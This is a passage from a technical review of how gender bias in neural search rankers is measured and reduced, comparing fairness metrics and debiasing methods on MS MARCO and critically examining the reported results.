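In tests on MS MARCO, Abolghasemi and colleagues found that NFaiRR and TExFAIR had a correlation of only 0.34 to 0.55 across queries. They warn that a developer who chooses a ranker partly for its fairness might choose a different one depending on which measure they use.

Bagheri had already taken part in a critical study of the older measures. Klasnja and colleagues ran the 1,765 neutral queries through BM25 and sorted them from most to least biased, once by NFaiRR and once by each version of ARaB. They divided each ordering into four equal groups and counted how many queries fell into the same group under NFaiRR and ARaB. In the two middle groups, only about half the queries did, compared with the quarter expected by chance. The overlap was higher for the most and least biased queries.

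The scores also depend on the list of gendered words. Klasnja and colleagues started with about 400 words and kept a random 25%, 50% or 75% of them. The range of scores changed considerably, and with fewer words all three measures distinguished less well between queries.

They also compared the measures with the LIWC word categories and found the strongest link with references to men. They inferred that NFaiRR itself may be biased towards men, because references to women were not among the five categories most closely linked to it. But the formula treats the two genders identically, so the bias more likely comes from the word list or from a collection in which most gendered passages are about men.

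Klasnja and colleagues concluded that a reduction in bias on some measures may not hold on others. For example, with BERT-Mini, gendered negatives gave a better NFaiRR than AdvBert (0.968 against 0.941), but AdvBert reduced the term-frequency ARaB further, to 0.008 compared with 0.015 for gendered negatives.

Measures that disagree on individual queries can still agree on the average effect of a treatment. In all six comparisons in the earlier table, gendered negatives improved NFaiRR and both versions of ARaB, but the size of the improvement varied greatly. For BERT on the 215 queries, NFaiRR rose by 8.8%, while Boolean ARaB fell only from 0.0157 to 0.0156.

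### Are neural rankers more biased than BM25?

The choice of measure can reverse the finding on whether neural rankers are more biased than BM25. Rekabsaz and Schedl found in 2020 that they nearly always were. Abolghasemi and colleagues tested ten neural rankers and found almost all of them significantly fairer than BM25 on both NFaiRR and TExFAIR. On the 1,765 neutral queries, BM25 had an NFaiRR of 0.723, and the neural rankers scored between 0.770 and 0.799.

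Both findings may be right, because ARaB averages scores across queries, so opposite biases cancel out. Suppose BM25 scores +0.5 on one query and −0.4 on another, and a neural ranker scores +0.1 on both. BM25's average is 0.05 and the neural ranker's is 0.1, even though the neural ranker is much closer to balance on each query. The two studies also used different rankers and may have used different word lists, so cancellation may not fully explain the disagreement.

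By the newer measures, replacing BM25 with a neural ranker improves both relevance and fairness. There is still weak evidence of a trade-off among the neural rankers. MiniLM had the highest MRR on the neutral queries, 0.383, but the lowest NFaiRR. ANCE had the highest NFaiRR but an MRR of only 0.306.

An unbiased ranker can also return biased results. Abolghasemi and colleagues swapped the gendered words throughout the collection, so that "he" became "she" and "son" became "daughter", and ran the queries again. On the neutral queries, BM25's rankings changed least, although its results had been the most biased. BM25 only matches the words in the query, so the gendered words in its results mostly reflect the collection. A debiasing method that ranks passages with gendered words lower corrects for the collection as well as for any bias in the ranker, which could reduce retrieval effectiveness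 more than correcting the ranker's bias alone.

### Word counts and human judgement

All these measures count words, and their results often differ from people's judgements. In *Towards Fair Rankings*, Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to label 893 MS MARCO passages as biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. They compared the labels with NFaiRR's neutrality scores using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. NFaiRR's kappa was 0.39 on these passages and 0.27 on Grep-BiasIR, while the best language model they tried on each dataset reached 0.57 and 0.86 respectively.

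One of their examples describes a nine-year-old patient who came to a clinic with "his mother", who had trouble managing "her sons's hair". NFaiRR treats the passage as neutral because its male and female words are balanced, while Mousavian and colleagues consider it biased towards men. But a medical report about a boy has to mention a boy, and it is not obvious that a search engine should rank it lower for that. The crowd workers agreed only moderately with each other, so their labels are an imperfect standard too.

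### What this means for the 2021 result

Bigdeli and colleagues found that query rewriting reduced bias on both versions of ARaB and on the LIWC measure. The result therefore does not depend on a single formula or word list, which answers part of the later criticism.

The experiment did not use NFaiRR, and none of its three measures assesses whether each document is balanced. If the researchers averaged signed ARaB scores over queries, as Rekabsaz and Schedl had done, some of the reduction could also have come from opposite gender leanings across queries cancelling out. The method takes its expansion words from less gendered documents, so NFaiRR would probably have improved too, but it might have improved by much less or much more than ARaB fell.

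None of this affects the finding on effectiveness, since MAP doesn't depend on how anyone measures bias. But that finding concerned BM25 with rewritten queries. When Bagheri's group later retrained neural rankers to avoid gendered passages, MRR on the neutral queries fell by 6.5% or more.

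## Adjustable trade-offs and evidence from inside the models, 2025 and 2026

Bagheri's group kept looking for ways to debias neural rankers while sacrificing less effectiveness. It tried changing the loss function, the ranker's internal representation and the weight of each training example.

### A penalty for gendered passages

A loss function measures how badly a neural ranker handles each training pair of one relevant and one irrelevant passage, and training adjusts the ranker to lower the loss. A common version is:

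loss = max(0, m − s⁺ + s⁻)

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the relevant and irrelevant passages, and m is the margin by which s⁺ should exceed s⁻.

SeyedSalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-aware Fair Neural Ranking for Addressing Stereotypical Gender Biases*, added the irrelevant passage's gender bias to its score, s⁻, in the loss. Suppose the margin is 1, the relevant passage scores 2.0 and the irrelevant one scores 0.8. Without the bias term, the gap exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero and the pair has no effect on training. If the irrelevant passage has a bias of 1, the loss becomes 1 − 2.0 + 1.8 = 0.8, and training pushes that passage further down.

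They left relevant passages alone because MS MARCO has an average of only 1.06 passages marked relevant per query, and a ranker that learns to avoid the only relevant one may never learn to recognize relevance.

Across five pre-trained language models, the change in MRR on the 215 socially sensitive queries ranged from −7.4% (BERT-Mini) to +9.8% (BERT-Tiny). On the 1,765 neutral queries, it ranged from −4.1% to +2.7%, but the method did little to reduce bias there. Term-frequency ARaB fell by at most 14% and rose very slightly for two of the five models.

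Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri (2025) extended the method to six variants in *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*. Each variant either penalises gendered passages or rewards balanced ones, among irrelevant passages, relevant passages or both. The table gives the change in MRR on the top ten results, averaged over five training runs.

| Variant | BERT-Mini, 215 queries | BERT-Mini, 1,765 queries | ELECTRA-small, 215 queries | ELECTRA-small, 1,765 queries |
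|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise irrelevant | −3.5% | −7.7% | −9.4% | −18.1% |
| Penalise relevant | +10.7% | +1.1% | +13.4% | +3.4% |
| Penalise both | +8.8% | −3.7% | +10.2% | −3.9% |
| Reward irrelevant | −16.0% | −28.2% | −14.9% | −12.4% |
| Reward relevant | −5.4% | −12.6% | −18.4% | −25.6% |
| Reward both | +10.8% | −2.5% | −4.5% | −6.5% |

MRR fell in 17 of the 24 comparisons, including 10 of the 12 on neutral queries, while bias fell in all 24. Term-frequency ARaB dropped by 76% in the case with the best MRR and by 80% in the case with the worst, so the size of the reduction doesn't determine the change in MRR. The drops ranged from 15% to 136%. The largest was for ELECTRA-small with both rewards on the 215 queries, where the results then favored the other gender, with a bias about a third as strong as before.

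The original 2022 design, in the first row, lowered MRR every time. In 2022, with ELECTRA-small on the neutral queries, it had lowered MRR by 0.5% and ARaB by 7%. In the later experiment, it lowered MRR by 18% and ARaB by 85%. The later version probably penalised bias more heavily, though its formula also differs in other ways.

Penalising relevant passages worked best, the opposite of what the group had expected in 2022. A change of sign partly explains this. The 2022 paper considered subtracting bias from s⁺, which raises the loss and would push gendered relevant passages up the ranking. The later formula adds bias to s⁺, so the loss reaches zero sooner and training stops promoting those passages. The ranker can still learn from them while their scores are poor. This explains why the harm to effectiveness could be small, but not why MRR rose.

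The printed bias score and the marks for statistical significance call for caution. The score is female minus male, so a penalty based on it would fall only on passages that lean female, though the researchers presumably used its absolute value. The significance marks are odd because, for BERT-Mini on the neutral queries, a rise of 1.1% is marked as significant but a fall of 7.7% isn't.

### What the group now called inherent

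λ sets the strength of the penalty, and here a higher λ means stronger debiasing. Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri varied it from 0.1 to 5 for the most successful variant, the penalty on relevant passages. As λ rose, every bias measure improved and MRR steadily fell. The same variant beat the untreated ranker in the table, so some settings improve both bias and MRR. Beyond those settings, a developer who wants less bias has to give up some effectiveness.

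Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri write that a fair ranker has to address "the inherent trade-offs between fairness and performance". In 2021 the group concluded that the trade-off does not always hold, and hoped that others would treat the two as goals that support each other. The two positions are compatible if the 2021 one applies to rankers with room for improvement and the later one to rankers without it. But the evidence is a curve for one method on one small model, which is not enough to show that the trade-off is inherent. In 2022 the group blamed AdvBert's losses on its design, in which two networks compete, and not on any necessary conflict between fairness and performance.

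The same 2025 paper also reports that gains in fairness "do not come at the cost of retrieval effectiveness", so the group had not settled on the new view.

### Separating gender from meaning

A different approach leaves the loss for relevance alone and changes what the ranker can use to compute it. Seyedsalehi, Salamat and colleagues (2025), in *Gender disentangled representation learning in neural rankers*, divided the list of numbers that represents a query and passage into two parts:

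1. One network computes relevance from the first part.
2. A second network predicts gender from the second part.
3. Both networks train at the same time, so that gender information should collect in the second part.
4. The finished ranker uses only the first part.

AdvBert tries to erase gender information, whereas this method tries to move it out of the way. The results depended heavily on the underlying language model:

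| Ranker | Queries | MRR | Change in MRR | ARaB, term frequency | NFaiRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 215 | 0.160 to 0.188 | +17% | 0.137 to 0.046 | 0.811 to 0.866 |
| MiniLM | 1,765 | 0.267 to 0.297 | +11% | 0.072 to 0.013 | 0.707 to 0.762 |
| BERT-Mini | 215 | 0.166 to 0.140 | −16% | 0.106 to 0.013 | 0.827 to 0.858 |
| BERT-Mini | 1,765 | 0.248 to 0.192 | −22% | 0.056 to 0.035 | 0.730 to 0.757 |

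Reducing bias this way improved retrieval effectiveness only with MiniLM, although the researchers write that it "does not compromise retrieval effectiveness but rather enhances it". They call the 16% loss with BERT-Mini "slight".

Even the MiniLM result probably has little to do with gender. The untreated ranker's MRR on the neutral queries was 0.267, while Abolghasemi and colleagues had measured 0.383 for a MiniLM ranker on the same queries. The untreated ranker therefore had plenty of room to improve, and a second training task may have helped it do so.

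It is also unclear how much gender information left the first part. The basic loss allows it to stay there if it helps predict relevance. The researchers tested how strongly the representations linked women with the arts and men with science. The link weakened by 24% in MiniLM and 17% in BERT-Mini, so most of it remained. They then added an adversary, much like AdvBert's, to remove gender from the first part, and concluded that this improved neither ranking nor bias.

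Combining disentanglement with gendered negative examples reduced retrieval effectiveness more clearly. For MiniLM on the neutral queries, gendered negatives alone raised NFaiRR from 0.707 to 0.881, a much larger gain than disentanglement achieved. They also raised MRR from 0.267 to 0.274, whereas the group had found a loss of MRR in 2022. Using both methods raised NFaiRR to 0.915 but lowered MRR to 0.239.

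The study also considered another kind of fairness: whether a ranker serves queries about women as well as queries about men. The untreated MiniLM ranker had an MRR of 0.394 on male queries and 0.318 on female queries. Disentanglement raised these to 0.409 and 0.351. Both scores rose and the gap between them narrowed, so effectiveness and this kind of fairness improved together.

### Learning from easier examples first

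The group's next two methods shift the emphasis of training as it proceeds. Seyedsalehi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Aware Curriculum Sampling For Fair Ranking*, introduced biased examples in stages so that the ranker could first learn relevance from less biased ones. They reported less bias "without sacrificing retrieval effectiveness".

Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, in *Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias*, a paper for the search conference WSDM that Bagheri co-wrote, dispensed with bias scores altogether. Their method gives each training example a weight:

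weight = 1 − λ × loss

The method scales the losses in each batch from 0 to 1. λ sets how strongly training favours easy examples, and falls to zero by the end. If λ starts at 0.8, the hardest example in a batch has a weight of 0.2 at first and 0.6 halfway through, while the easiest has a weight of 1 throughout.

The researchers expect this to reduce bias because MS MARCO's queries about men match their relevant passages more closely than queries about women do, so gendered differences in the data affect the loss. They acknowledge that many high-loss examples are simply difficult.

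They report that bias fell by up to 95% on the 215 queries and up to 42% on the 1,765, while MRR held steady or rose slightly. They also offer a proof that the gap in loss between female and male passages never grows during training. The proof's central formula implies that ordinary training, where λ is zero, would leave that gap unchanged to a first approximation. That isn't true in general, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

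Their comparison with other methods on the 1,765 queries was as follows:

| Method | MRR | ARaB, term frequency | NFaiRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced training | 0.288 | 0.072 | 0.779 |
| Loss penalty | 0.259 | 0.095 | 0.729 |
| Disentanglement | 0.257 | 0.415 | 0.732 |
| Gendered negatives | 0.256 | 0.076 | 0.820 |
| AdvBert | 0.202 | 0.226 | 0.713 |
| CODER | 0.0001 | 0.037 | 0.840 |

Self-paced training had the best MRR by a wide margin. But gendered negatives did better on NFaiRR, so self-paced training wasn't consistently the least biased of the usable methods, contrary to what Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues claim.

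The figures for the other methods are hard to trust. Disentanglement has an ARaB of 0.415 here, more than ten times its score with either model in its own study and far worse than the untreated rankers in that study. AdvBert's MRR on these queries is 0.202 here but 0.008 in the disentanglement study. The underlying models differ, but that can hardly explain such large gaps. Comparing each treated ranker with its own untreated version is probably more reliable than comparing the methods with one another.

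### The case of CODER

Zerveas and colleagues built CODER to score a large set of candidate documents for a query together, and trained it with a penalty for ranking gendered documents highly. In *Mitigating Bias in Search Results Through Contextual Document Reranking and Neutrality Regularization* (2022), they reported that it could reduce bias much more than adversarial training could. They also found that its results were significantly more relevant at the same level of debiasing, and that the strength of debiasing was easier to control.

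In the self-paced study, CODER's MRR on the 215 queries is 0.0014, below the average of about 0.003 expected from randomly ordering 1,000 candidates, one of them relevant. The ranker has stopped working, so this result can't be a reasonable compromise between bias and relevance.

The number also doesn't seem to come from a new test. All six of CODER's scores for the top ten match those for BERT-Mini in the disentanglement study. For the top 20, the self-paced study gives an MRR of 0.0001, which is impossible because looking further down the list can't lower MRR. The earlier study has 0.0014 there too.

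Seyedsalehi, Salamat and colleagues say they checked the very low figures with CODER's creators, who confirmed them, so CODER may collapse under some settings. But the creators' main claim was about relevance at equal levels of debiasing, and a comparison with a collapsed ranker does not test that.

### Turning down two components

Afzali and colleagues, who are outside the group, avoided some of these problems by adjusting a trained ranker and leaving everything else unchanged. They used a Backpack model, which represents each word by several fixed lists of numbers, called senses, and combines them according to context. To find the senses most sensitive to gender, they looked for those in which paired words such as "he" and "she" point in nearly opposite directions.

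They multiplied the contribution of the two most sensitive senses by λ, so a lower λ means stronger debiasing and λ = 1 changes nothing. At λ = 0.5, term-frequency ARaB on the neutral queries fell from 0.064 to 0.056, a 12.5% drop. MRR on MS MARCO's general queries fell from 0.334 to 0.330 at λ = 0.7 and to 0.325 at λ = 0.5, the latter a 2.7% drop from 0.334.

Afzali and colleagues describe this as a controllable trade-off, and it is mild. The weakened ranker still beat a GPT-2 ranker of the same size, which had an MRR of 0.316. But they did not report MRR on the neutral queries, where gendered negatives had reduced BERT's effectiveness about twice as much as on general queries.

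### Where gender and relevance meet

The loss may occur because the parts of a model that respond to gender also have other functions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) looked for those parts in five bi-encoders, which are rankers that turn the query and the document into separate lists of numbers and compare them. They used the male, female and neutral documents in Grep-BiasIR as test data.

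Their main technique, patching, works like this:

1. The model processes two versions of a document that differ in one word.
2. The researchers save its internal values from both runs.
3. They run the lower-scoring version again, but replace one component's values with those from the other run.
4. They measure how far the score moves towards that of the higher-scoring version.

If the score changes, that component accounts for some of the difference between the two. Gender information entered with the words themselves and reached the final representation mainly through a few attention heads in the last layers. Attention heads let the model combine information from different words. MiniLM was a partial exception because its effects were weaker and spread over more heads.

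The researchers then replaced the output of these heads with its average value. This reduced the score differences overall, but not for the documents with the largest gaps between a gendered and a neutral version. In many of those cases, the neutral word also appeared in the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?", so the neutral version scored higher partly because it matched the query. The same heads also attended more to words from the query in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones, which suggests that they carry both gender and word-matching information.

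Switching off such a head would therefore probably harm relevance, but a more precise intervention might not. A head's output is a list of numbers, and gender and word matching can correspond to different directions in it. If the two directions are orthogonal in the geometric sense, meaning at right angles, removing the gender direction leaves the matching signal intact. If they are at 45 degrees, removing it shortens the matching signal by 29%. Chen and colleagues did not measure the angle.

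They tried steering, which adds the average difference between male and female versions to the model's internal values, multiplied by a chosen strength. Steering the attention heads shifted the model's preference towards female or male documents, depending on the direction. Steering the initial representations of gendered words shrank the difference whichever direction they chose, perhaps only because it added noise. They warn that steering the heads could also disturb word matching, but they did not test how well the steered models retrieved relevant documents. Their study identifies a plausible cause of the trade-off but does not show that reducing bias must make retrieval less effective.

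### Detecting bias without word lists

All the debiasing studies above measured bias by counting gendered words, so a reader might not recognise some of the reductions they report as less bias. Mousavian and colleagues tested language models as an alternative. At their best, the models agreed with human labels better than word counting did, but they did not do so with every prompt.

On the MS MARCO passages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached its kappa of 0.57 only when the prompt included one example. Without one it scored 0.22, worse than the word counts. Its best accuracy was 82%, compared with 71% for always answering "neutral", since 636 of the 893 passages were neutral.

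Mousavian and colleagues also turned the labels into a score for whole rankings, CWEx:

CWEx = α × N − (1 − α) × |M − F|

N, M and F are the shares of exposure that go to neutral, male-biased and female-biased passages, with more weight on higher ranks. A higher α puts more value on neutral passages and less on balance between the other two groups. They compared four rankers on the neutral queries, using the crowd workers' labels for CWEx:

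| Ranker | MRR | CWEx, α = 0.5 | NFaiRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.1542 | 0.093 | 0.878 |
| TinyBERT | 0.3495 | 0.155 | 0.926 |
| BERT-Large | 0.3503 | 0.165 | 0.922 |
| MiniLM | 0.3834 | 0.170 | 0.915 |

Among the three neural rankers, NFaiRR falls as MRR rises, which looks like a trade-off. With human labels and α = 0.5, the order reverses, so the most effective ranker is also the fairest. At α = 0.7, BERT-Large moves just ahead of MiniLM. The fairness scores come from only 20 queries, so these small differences could be due to chance.
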